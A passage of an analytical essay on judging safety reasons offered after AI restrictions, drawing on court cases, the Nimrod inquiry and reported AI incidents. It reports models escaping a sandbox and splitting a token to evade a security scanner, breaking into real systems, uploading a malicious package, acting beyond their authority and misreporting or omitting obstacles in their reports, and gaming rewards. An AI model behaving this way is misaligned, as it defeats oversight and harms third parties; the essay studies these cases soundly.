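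Anthropic might not have been able to use this rule against the June directive, which restricted two products and didn't label the company an enemy. If the rule did apply, the government would have to explain what harm a written warning would have done. A warning can defeat an asset freeze, but telling Anthropic that its model had a flaw would not have made the flaw worse, and officials had already been discussing it with the company by phone for hours. The government's best argument would be that every extra hour online was dangerous. That might justify a very short deadline, but officials could still have emailed a one-page summary of the evidence at 1 p.m.

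Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* relays a Politico report in which a senior White House official described the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours". If notes of those calls confirm this, officials tried a less restrictive measure first, which counts in the government's favor.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, gave its reasons immediately when it restricted ChatGPT on 30 March 2023. Its president signed an urgent order temporarily stopping OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The order listed four grounds: OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for training on it, produced inaccurate information about people and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it was doing about these problems, and it blocked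 ChatGPT in Italy.

The urgency was less convincing than the reasons. ChatGPT had been public for four months, and three of the grounds described how it had worked since launch. The Garante's press release also mentioned a leak of users' conversations and payment details on 20 March, which better explains why the regulator acted that month.

The Garante followed up well, though. On 11 April it set out the conditions OpenAI had to meet to have the order suspended. Most of these had a 30 April deadline, including a clear privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and an age check. OpenAI could add a stronger age-verification system later. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

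In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. The regulator repeated its complaints about legal basis, transparency and age checks, and added that OpenAI had failed to report the March leak. A reviewer would call most of this an elaboration, because anyone could match the main charges to an order dated 20 months earlier. The Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later. Those proceedings concerned the fine, so they don't settle whether the Garante was right to act so quickly in 2023.

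### A timetable for reviewing an emergency restriction

A reviewer can be generous at first and become stricter as the emergency recedes.

| Point | Late material to accept | What silence implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First day | Notes, messages and accounts of calls that show what people knew, even if someone wrote them up that night | Very little about motive, but failing to name any feared harm is already a fault of process |
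| First fortnight | A fuller account of the first-day reason, the evidence behind it and new tests of it; a new reason only as grounds for a new decision | Growing doubt that the stated reason was operative, unless a closed file explains the silence |
| Expiry | Any lawful reason, old or new, if the decision-maker uses it to decide again on current evidence | The restriction should lapse |

The two-week period is a rule of thumb, but the examples suggest it is realistic. The Garante published its conditions after 12 days, and Lutnick sent his second letter after 14. Within the two weeks, the affected party should have seen a summary of the evidence and had a chance to answer it.

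If an order has no expiry date, the reviewer should choose one, such as 30 days, and tell the decision-maker. A renewal after that date is a new decision, so it can be justified by a danger that nobody had noticed at the start.

By this timetable, the explanation for the Fable directive was tolerable on the first day, because Lutnick named a harm and the phone calls could fill in some of what his letter left out. It was worse over the next two weeks, when the public explanations came mainly from Sacks and unnamed officials, who didn't all give the same reason. A reviewer on 26 June should have asked Commerce for a dated list of its documents, including any classified ones, before deciding whether the reasons were written late or just hadn't been published.

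The hardest case is an order that reaches its expiry date when the agency has made a frightening claim but has not properly explained the restriction. A court could extend the order for a few days if an official swears to the evidence and says what will be ready by the new date. A second extension should require test results that someone outside the agency has been able to check.

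## Restrictions that developers place on their own models and customers

*Chenery* and the European duty to state reasons apply only to public bodies, so a court can't cancel a private developer's restriction just because the developer wrote its safety rationale afterward. The timing matters only if another rule entitles an outsider to a true explanation, or makes the restriction unlawful without a good one. Those rules come from contracts, competition law, disclosure laws and the developer's own published promises.

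### When a contract lets the developer explain later

Contract law allows reasons offered after a decision much more readily than public law does. In *Boston Deep Sea Fishing v Ansell* (1888), an English company dismissed its managing director and discovered afterwards that he had taken a secret commission on the building of its boats. The Court of Appeal let the company defend the dismissal on that ground. The US Supreme Court stated the same general rule in *College Point Boat Corporation v. United States* (1925).

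Suppose a developer closed a software firm's account on Monday because the firm had signed with a rival, then found on Thursday that someone at the firm had been using the account to write attack code. If the code already existed on Monday and the contract allowed immediate closure for misuse, the developer could defend the closure with a fact it hadn't known at the time. A federal agency that tried this would lose under *Chenery*. The developer's defense would be weaker if the contract promised the firm a warning and time to fix the problem, because the firm might have dismissed the person responsible and kept its account.

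Some contracts let the developer judge whether a customer is a risk. English courts check such judgments for honesty and basic rationality. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), a ship's engineer disappeared in the Atlantic and his employer concluded that he had killed himself, so his widow lost a death benefit. The UK Supreme Court held that the employer didn't have good enough evidence for such a serious conclusion. A customer whom a developer cuts off as a security risk could ask what evidence the developer had that day, so records made at the time are important here too.

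Developers can also face legal consequences for misleading the public. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims to customers, and investors can sue over false statements that affect share prices. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings when they publicly took different positions on safety pauses in August 2026. An invented safety reason could mislead investors if it hid a shortage of chips or a disappointing product.

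### Capacity, rivalry, publicity and legal exposure

A developer that is short of computing capacity tends to limit how much people use a model, while one that fears misuse tends to limit who uses it and for what. A reviewer can compare the restriction with usage caps, serving costs and chip delivery dates from the same weeks. The reviewer can also check whether the developer lifted the restriction just after adding chips, which suggests the reason was capacity, or just after adding safeguards, which suggests it was safety.

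A restriction is more likely to be motivated by rivalry if it applies to competitors but not to others who pose the same risk. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it included a covert intervention that made the model less useful to anyone it detected building a competing frontier AI, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. The model's biology, chemistry and cyber classifiers sent risky prompts to an older model, but this intervention did not, and it did not notify the user. Anthropic later changed course, and *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 will refuse such prompts or pass them to another model, and will notify the user either way.

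Someone could defend the limit on safety grounds, since helping anyone build powerful AI may be dangerous. A reviewer could test that defense by asking whether Anthropic placed comparable limits on its own researchers, and whether the limit also affected university groups with nothing to sell. Keeping the limit secret made it worse, because customers can't challenge a limit they don't know about.

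A desire for publicity can explain a restriction only if the public knows about it. *Behold Mythos!* notes that some observers suspected Anthropic of emphasising the dangers of its Mythos models to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology. That suspicion cannot apply to a restriction Anthropic imposed in April 2026, when it froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month after finding that some of them rewarded cheating. The company described the freeze more than four months later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It may have wanted good publicity by then, but that would explain the disclosure, not the freeze.

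Legal exposure is the hardest motive to separate from safety, because companies get sued when their products hurt people. A developer that stops a model from attacking strangers' computers protects those strangers and also protects itself from lawsuits. The scope of the restriction may help reviewers tell the two motives apart. If lawyers limited it to customers in places with strict liability laws and left the same dangerous feature on everywhere else, the developer was probably thinking about lawsuits.

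### Five restrictions and their first public reasons

These cases differ in how soon the developer explained itself and in how much an outsider could check.

| Restriction | When it began | First public reason | What an outsider could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 | February 2019 | Same day: people might misuse it to generate deceptive text | Smaller versions, and later an independent copy |
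| Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview | Announced April 2026 | With the announcement: a large jump in capabilities | Software flaws it found, once someone had patched them |
| OpenAI's pause of an internal model | No date given | 20 July 2026, after the pause had ended: the model evaded its controls | A public GitHub submission, but not the pause |
| Anthropic's halt to cyber evaluations | 23 July 2026 | 30 July: models had broken into real systems | Records held by the affected organizations and an evaluation partner |
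| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September 2026 | Same day: the model exceeded its authority and misreported its actions | Nothing directly, but later models allow a comparison |

When OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 in February 2019, it promptly explained that it was withholding the full model because people could use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. (Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, says OpenAI released GPT-2 after six months, which fits the August version.) By November, two graduate students had trained and published a copy of similar size, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Romero still isn't sure whether the delay was a marketing gimmick, though he leans towards believing OpenAI. Reviewers can't settle that question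 from the prompt explanation or the lack of strong evidence of misuse.

### Did Anthropic have the capacity to release Mythos?

Anthropic also gave its reason straight away when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to partners working on cyber defense. In the model's system card, a report on its capabilities and test results, Anthropic wrote that a "large increase in capabilities" had led it to decide against general release. Anthropic didn't fully control the timing of the publicity, because Fortune (2026) had revealed the model's existence in March after a data leak.

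Anthropic said it restricted the model purely for safety, but skeptics wondered whether it couldn't handle the extra demand. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that skeptics pressed this accusation harder as outside analysis suggested the model might be less dangerous than claimed.

iTnews reports that after 22 June, subscribers would have to buy usage credits for Fable 5 until "sufficient capacity" allowed Anthropic to restore the model to their plans. So Anthropic was short of capacity in June and may well have been in April. But it could evidently ration a popular model by charging more for it, and it opened access to the public while capacity was still tight, once it had new safeguards. Limited capacity therefore doesn't explain well why Anthropic chose cyber defenders in April and released a public version in June, though it may have made waiting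 easier.

A safety reason is more believable if acting on it was expensive. In October Amodei answered a critic by listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by keeping Mythos-class models from general release between February and June. But Anthropic gave up fewer sales, and deserves less credit for the delay, if it couldn't have served the customers anyway.

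The four months also include some time when the model wasn't finished. Anthropic says that in February it rolled back three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model learned to game its rewards. A reviewer checking Amodei's claim should ask when the model was ready to sell and how many customers Anthropic expected to be able to serve then.

### Pauses that outsiders heard about afterwards

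OpenAI disclosed on 20 July 2026, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, that it had paused internal access to a model designed to work alone for long periods. It had restored limited access several weeks before the disclosure. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public project it was working on were to submit results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and submitted its results on GitHub. In another task, it split an access token in two so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.

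OpenAI didn't say when the pause began or ended. The GitHub submission, number 287 in that project, helps a little with the start date because GitHub's server recorded when it arrived and other participants cited it in their own entries. If the incident helped cause the pause, as OpenAI says, the pause began after the submission arrived. But the submission doesn't show how the model got out or whether OpenAI then paused anything. To confirm the pause, a reviewer would need logs showing when staff lost and regained access.

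OpenAI published this account a day before disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It may have wanted to get a reassuring story out first. But a motive for publishing in July wouldn't show why the company had paused the model weeks earlier.

Anthropic explained its halt on cyber evaluations a week after imposing it. On 23 July, after the Hugging Face disclosure, it began reviewing 141,006 of its cyber evaluation runs, and it stopped all cyber evaluations that day because some transcripts suggested that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. One model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems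 had run it.

A reviewer could confirm what the models did without relying on Anthropic. The evaluation partner, Irregular, was conducting its own investigation, and PyPI's security systems had removed the package. Anthropic was also discussing a review with METR, an independent evaluator, that would include access to all the transcripts. To date the halt, the reviewer would still need Anthropic's or Irregular's logs.

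Anthropic changed its diagnosis of the incidents. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was more to blame than the models' behaviour. On 31 August it also blamed two alignment problems, saying that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of "misalignment of this severity".

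The original reason for the halt still holds, since models were getting into systems they shouldn't, whatever the cause. The new diagnosis is less flattering to Anthropic than the old one, so the company is unlikely to have invented it to look good. But it changes what would justify ending the restriction. Fixing the sandbox would have been enough if the test setup had been the whole problem.

The August account also disclosed that Anthropic had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. This kind of training rewards a model for completing tasks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) treated the pause as news. Anthropic didn't give the dates. According to Axios, Anthropic was insisting in mid-August that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. If the pause was already under way, that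 statement left out something important. The training logs would show whether it was.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, gave the newspaper her reasons the same day. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* summarises her as saying that the model pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* quotes her as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas.

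Outsiders couldn't test GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI never released it, but they could look at the company's next release, GPT-6.1 Terra, which came out in October. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Terra meets the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities, the higher of the company's two danger levels. Dangerous cyber skills alone therefore don't explain why OpenAI held back Astra. OpenAI also says Terra is more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and admit its limitations, which fits Jain's explanation.

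The release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November fits less well with one of OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1, "how it communicates back to the user", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had reported that the original GPT-6 Astra was better than an earlier model at staying within its authorized scope. GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

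GPT-6.1 may have been much worse than GPT-6.2, and leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than lying about an action. OpenAI may also have lowered its standard. The company was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut. Scores for all three models on the same tests would help a reviewer decide, as would any document from before 28 September that defines the standard.

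### What reviewers can now demand

OpenAI had written one relevant rule before it restricted the first Astra model. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company must then halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, according to Help Net Security.

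On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level, and that it was pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as the two reasons for strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI later wrote that it had paused certain training for two weeks after the incident, and had restarted a large training run on 28 August with new requirements in place. A reviewer can check whether those requirements were dated before 28 August, and whether they amount to the safeguards the framework calls for.

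The framework also has staff report on a model's capabilities and safeguards to an internal advisory group, which makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. Those reports and recommendations would be the best record of a decision to restrict a dangerous model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies on periodic Risk Reports, in which the company explains the dangers of its models and what it is doing about them. The reports can show that Anthropic knew of a danger by a particular date, but they aren't designed to explain why it turned away a particular customer. Both frameworks are voluntary, and neither gives outsiders a general right to see internal records.

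California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some of these promises legal force. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, send summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models to the state, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If a developer redacts a published document for security reasons, it must keep the full version for five years, so a reviewer with the power to obtain the full version should ask for it.

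The law doesn't require a memo for each restriction, but it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. As worded, the ban covers exaggerating a danger as well as playing it down. A company could therefore break the law without releasing anything if it excused a shortage of chips by falsely claiming that its model could help cause a catastrophe.

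AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. The Illinois law adds outside audits. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own framework will examine a restriction only if the framework covers it.

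Congress may override the state rules, but it hadn't passed a law doing so by late November. The proposed FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, although one of its sponsors now wants to let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

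The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and to withhold, restrict or withdraw a model that exceeds that level. When they put a model on the market, they must give the Commission's AI Office a report justifying the decision to release it. A developer that decides against releasing a model doesn't have to submit that report, but may still have risk assessments.

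| Source of the duty | Does it cover a decision to release? | Does it cover a decision to restrict? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes, through Risk Reports and system cards | Partly: the reports describe dangers and safeguards, not each refusal |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes | Yes at the Critical level, where it can require a halt to development |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, through a transparency report | Indirectly, through incident reports and the ban on misleading statements |
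| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Indirectly, mainly through incident reports |
| Illinois's audit law | Yes, as part of a developer's safety practices | Only if the developer's framework covers the restriction |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, through a report to the AI Office | It can require a restriction, but has no separate report for one |

A developer can therefore close a customer's account, citing safety, without creating any of these records. The customer usually has to rely on the contract or, if the developer has enough market power, on competition law.

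### When safety keeps a competitor out

American competition law allows late reasons but lets judges and juries decide whether they are pretexts. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), Kodak had stopped selling copier parts to independent repair firms. It said it was protecting repair quality, because customers would blame its machines for the independents' bad work. The Supreme Court sent the case to trial, partly because Kodak still let customers repair their own machines, and those customers were just as likely to blame Kodak for their own mistakes. The developer in the running example would similarly have to explain why it kept the scanning feature in its own coding tool.

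Kodak later also argued that it was entitled to withhold parts protected by patents. In 1997 a federal appeals court in California presumed that this was a valid business reason, but found that the jury would probably have rejected it as a pretext. Only 65 of the thousands of parts were patented, and Kodak's parts manager testified that patents "did not cross [his] mind" when the policy began. In 2000, however, the federal appeals court that specialises in patents refused to examine Xerox's motive in a similar dispute. A developer that cites its intellectual property to justify a restriction may therefore fare better in some courts than in others.

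Under *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the challenger must first show that a monopolist's conduct harms competition. The monopolist can then offer a justification that isn't a pretext, and the challenger must rebut it or show that the harm outweighs the benefit. Microsoft won on one point because the government didn't rebut its technical reasons for sometimes overriding users' choice of browser. It lost on another because it gave no good reason for preventing users from removing its browser in the usual way.

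In United States v. Microsoft, the appeals court said it focused on the effect of Microsoft's conduct and considered intent only where it helped predict that effect. A dominant AI developer could therefore win an antitrust case with a technical explanation that its engineers first wrote down for the trial, if the explanation is true and strong enough. Judges will find it harder to believe if documents from when the restriction was imposed show managers discussing only how to hurt a rival.

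Courts are less sympathetic when companies agree among themselves to restrict something. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers who want to slow down together should be careful for the same reason, even if they are all sincere.

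European judges heard a very similar safety defense in *Hilti v Commission* (1991). Hilti made nail guns and tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails, which it claimed were dangerous. The court noted that Hilti had never asked the British authorities to rule that the nails were unsafe. It added that it is not a dominant company's role to remove products from the market on its own initiative because it thinks they're dangerous. A dominant AI developer that blocks a rival's tool as unsafe without warning any regulator would have the same difficulty defending the block on safety grounds.

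The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further for a few large companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, such as Apple and Google's parent company, Alphabet. When they have to open an operating system to other companies' products, they can take only security measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and "duly justified". The gatekeeper has to prove this, even if nobody doubts its sincerity. If Google blocked a rival AI assistant from an Android feature because of a security flaw, it would need to show that fixing the flaw or asking for the user's permission wouldn't have been enough.

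The Act's security clauses don't require the gatekeeper to write its justification before acting. But gatekeepers must send the Commission detailed compliance reports and update them every year. If a rival complains about a security measure that isn't in the latest report, the Commission has good reason to ask when the gatekeeper first thought it was necessary.

### The risk of punishing caution

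Companies could respond to this scrutiny by becoming less cautious. A developer earns money if it releases a doubtful model but has to answer questions about its motives if it holds the model back. Pauses are also easy to hide. If OpenAI and Anthropic had expected investigators to demand their emails after each disclosure, they might have published much less in July and August.

Reviewers have good reason to scrutinize internal pauses less closely, because a developer that stops its own training bears most of the losses, and outsiders usually lose little if it misstates why. They have more reason to investigate if the developer asks for credit, as Amodei did in October. When a company defends its strategy by listing what it has sacrificed for safety, reviewers can fairly ask how much it gave up.

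The objection is much weaker for restrictions on customers and rivals, because the burden falls on them and the developer may profit. Leaving those restrictions unexamined would encourage companies to call commercial decisions safety measures. It would also make honest warnings less believable.

American law protects caution in other fields. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person can't use a company's later safety improvements to prove that it was negligent. Pilots who accidentally break a rule and promptly report it to a NASA-run system can avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. Reviewers of AI restrictions could similarly agree not to treat a pause as an admission that the model was unsafe, and not to criticise a developer merely because its fears proved groundless.

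They can't make that promise for everyone else. Courts often hold that Rule 407 covers the improvement itself but not the company's analysis of what went wrong, so a frank memo about a dangerous model could still help someone sue its developer. A legislature that wants developers to write such memos promptly may have to limit how plaintiffs can use them.

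## Testing the safety claim today and choosing a finding

A late safety reason may still be true, so the reviewer has to test the danger itself, whatever the file shows about motive.

There are five tests:

1. Reproduce the evidence.
2. Compare the restricted system with similar systems that the decision-maker left alone.
3. Compare the scope of the restriction with the stated danger.
4. Look for less restrictive measures.
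5. Compare the decision-maker's other conduct with the stated fear.

The order saves work, because there is little point in looking for a milder way to control a danger that nobody can find.

### Reproducing the evidence

The reviewer should have someone repeat the original test on the version of the model that the decision-maker restricted, with the same tools and settings, and then on the current version. The first result shows whether the fear was reasonable at the time, and the second shows whether it still is.

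A safety claim can pass when tested as of the original decision and fail when tested today. When the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, it relied partly on tasks that Claude had refused to do for the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that Anthropic later resolved those problems. The judges could still count the refusals because they were reviewing a past decision, but old refusals don't show that the danger exists today.

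One run without a scan proves very little, because a language model can behave differently each time. If the true scanning rate in the running example is 7.5 percent, a tester who repeats the task 20 times has about a one-in-five chance of seeing no scans, and might report that the fault has gone. With 40 runs, the chance falls to about 4 percent. The reviewer should decide the number of runs and define what counts as a scan before testing starts, so that nobody can stop when the results are convenient.

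The reviewer also has to check the step from the test result to the harm. The ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, warns its inspectors about authors who make an unsupported assumption early in a safety argument and later treat it as fact, such as the assumption that two safety systems are far enough apart in the event of a fire. A late memo can contain the same mistake. If the testers saw the scans on a closed laboratory network, somebody still has to show that the model does the same on a network like a customer's, and explain what harm a scan does there, since a scan by itself mostly reveals which machines and services respond.

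### Comparing the restriction with the danger

The second test is to run the same tasks on comparable systems that the decision-maker did not restrict. If they behave just as badly, the danger doesn't explain why the decision-maker singled out one of them. The danger may still be real, and the right response might then be to restrict the others too. The decision-maker may also have a good reason for treating them differently, for example that the restricted model has ten times as many users or that its competitors monitor for misuse. The reviewer can check those claims too.

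This test would have been useful in the Pentagon's case. Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude that prevent the model from performing tasks", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. An evaluator could give the disputed tasks to the models the Pentagon kept and count the refusals. If those models refused as often as Claude, the refusals would be a poor reason for excluding only Claude, although Anthropic's contract terms might still be a good reason.

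The reviewer should compare the restriction's scope with the danger by listing the users, functions and places it covers, and how long it lasts, then looking for evidence of danger for each. *MASSC Issue 3*, a British manual on safety cases for military aircraft, calls it "simply unrealistic" to argue that an aircraft is acceptably safe however and wherever anyone uses it. It is usually just as unrealistic to argue that a model is too dangerous for every use. A restriction can also be suspiciously narrow. If it leaves the riskiest use untouched, the decision-maker either had another reason for the restriction or hadn't thought the danger through.

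Searching for less restrictive measures matters more when the rationale was written after the restriction, because its author already has a decision to defend. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has found that operators sometimes choose a course of action first and then add an argument that it reduces the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The ONR thinks operators who didn't look at the options properly at the start are unlikely to meet that standard.

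In the running example, the reviewer can make a quick first estimate from the test logs. The two tests produced 12 runs with an unrequested scan and 148 without. For each possible measure, the reviewer can count how many of the 12 scans it would have stopped and how many of the 148 harmless runs it would have interrupted. Asking users to approve every connection to a new machine might stop all the scans but interrupt a lot of ordinary work. If the measure instead blocks well-known scanning programs, it might interrupt almost nothing but miss scans the model runs with its own code. An evaluator should then try the best candidate on the live model, since a blocked model may look for a way around the measure, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it found a hole in its sandbox.

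Anthropic also argued in Washington that an immediate designation wasn't the only reasonable option, but the court rejected that argument, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Even if the court was right about March, a better safeguard could later make another option reasonable.

The last test compares the decision-maker's other conduct with the stated fear. It comes last because it shows what people believed, and they may have been wrong. The California court used this test when it contrasted the Pentagon's fear of sabotage with its plan to keep using Claude for up to six months. An organisation that keeps using a model it calls dangerous may be insincere, or it may be careless about a real danger. In the running example, the reviewer should ask whether the developer warned users of its own tool about the scanning, and whether anyone was working on a fix.

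### What an independent expert can supply

Some of these tests need access to the model or to secret material, which the reviewer may not have or may not know how to use.

| Test | Does it need model access? | Does it need secret material? | What an independent expert can supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduce the evidence | Yes, to the old and current versions | Sometimes, if the method would help attackers | A repeat test, publishing the results but not the method |
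| Compare similar systems | Yes, to each of them | Rarely | The same tasks for every system, scored by people who don't know which system they are scoring |
| Compare scope and danger | Usually not | Sometimes, if the system has classified uses | A list of the uses that the evidence covers |
| Look for milder measures | Yes, for live trials | Sometimes, if the safeguards themselves are secret | The share of dangerous and harmless runs that each measure stops |
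| Compare other conduct | No | Often, including private messages and classified plans | An explanation of technical records, such as how quickly staff could have switched the system off |

*MASSC Issue 3* recommends that whoever checks a safety case be free of undue commercial pressure and of pressure from colleagues or superiors. This is hard in AI, because evaluators often depend on developers for access and may want more work from them. It helps if the reviewer chooses the expert who checks the case, even if the developer pays. US federal judges can appoint their own experts under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and both sides can question those experts. Auditors and regulators can often arrange something similar by contract.

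Both sides should see the test plan before the expert starts, unless the plan itself is secret. Each can then object to the tasks or the settings without knowing which result the objection will favour. The expert should report every run, including those that failed for technical reasons.

If the material is classified, the reviewer needs an expert with the right clearance. The expert can publish the model version, the number of runs and the results, and put the rest in a sealed annex. The expert should also say publicly whether the classified material supports the reason the decision-maker gave, or only some other reason.

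### The Nimrod safety case

Independent experts are useful only if they do the work, as the loss of Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 shows. The reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005.

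Those involved in the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, this assumption reduced the safety case to a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished. The ministry's team didn't read the reports carefully. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of them.

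One open hazard, H73, concerned a very hot duct in a bay where fuel could collect and where there was no fire suppression system. The ministry's team later rated the hazard as tolerable. Haddon-Cave thought it most likely that fuel had overflowed during refuelling and that the duct had ignited it.

The safety case already listed the fatal hazard, so an auditor who checked only for that would have been satisfied. The test ticket in the running example could mislead a reviewer in the same way, because it proves that someone recorded a problem but not that anyone assessed it.

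In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the staff who flew and maintained the Nimrods had no part in the safety case, and that very few knew it existed. He complained that people writing military safety cases generally set out to argue that equipment was safe, when they should have been asking what might make it unsafe.

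His review recommended short, readable documents, written in-house with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He wanted to call them "Risk Cases", to remind authors that their job was to manage risk and not to assume safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the MAA, the military aviation regulator set up after the review. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, a paper written after the review, found good examples in several industries but still found many more in which people weren't using safety cases effectively.

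The Nimrod's safety case defended the continued use of an aircraft, whereas a late rationale defends a restriction. Someone defending a restriction is more likely to assume danger than safety, and to leave out clean test runs, milder measures and the needs of people who lost access. A false assumption of danger can also last longer. The fire exposed the false assumption about the Nimrod, but if an official bans a harmless model, nobody can show that it is harmless by using it. This is partly why restrictions need expiry dates and fresh tests.

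The difference also affects who should bear the burden of proof. The ONR's advice on safety cases is to "assume it's unsafe until proven safe", which makes sense when a company wants to run a reactor. A legislature could reasonably apply the same rule to every AI model above a certain level of capability before its release. But nobody can prove that a large language model is safe in every use, so an official could cite this rule to ban any model. Someone who restricts one model and leaves similar ones alone should first have to show what is dangerous about that one.

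Haddon-Cave agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety specialists at the University of York, that trying to "reverse engineer" a safety case years after it was due does more harm than good. For the same reason, a reviewer shouldn't ask a developer to reconstruct the memo it should have written in March. The developer should write a new one, dated today and based on current evidence. McDermid and Kelly also thought that authors should argue that the risks are controlled rather than claim that the system is safe. Likewise, a developer should state which risk a restriction reduces and by how much.

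### Five possible findings

Once the reviewer has answers about motive, process and present risk, there are five findings to choose from.

| Finding | When it fits | Consequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the original decision | Safety was an operative reason, the process was adequate and the scope was reasonable on what people knew | The restriction is valid from its first day, even if new evidence later justifies ending it |
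| Accept the restriction from now on only | The original decision was faulty, but current tests confirm the danger and no milder measure would be enough | The restriction stays, but the earlier period remains unjustified, which may matter for refunds or damages |
| Send it back for a fresh decision | There are several lawful ways to respond and the choice belongs to the decision-maker, or important evidence is missing | The decision-maker gets a deadline, and the reviewer settles whether the restriction applies in the meantime |
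| Narrow it or give it an expiry date | The danger is real but smaller than the restriction, or the evidence will soon be out of date | Only the justified part survives, and it ends on a fixed date unless someone renews it on current evidence |
| Set it aside | The evidence shows no danger that could justify it, or the decision was unlawful in a way that a better explanation can't cure | The restriction ends, but the decision-maker can impose a new one on new and lawful grounds |

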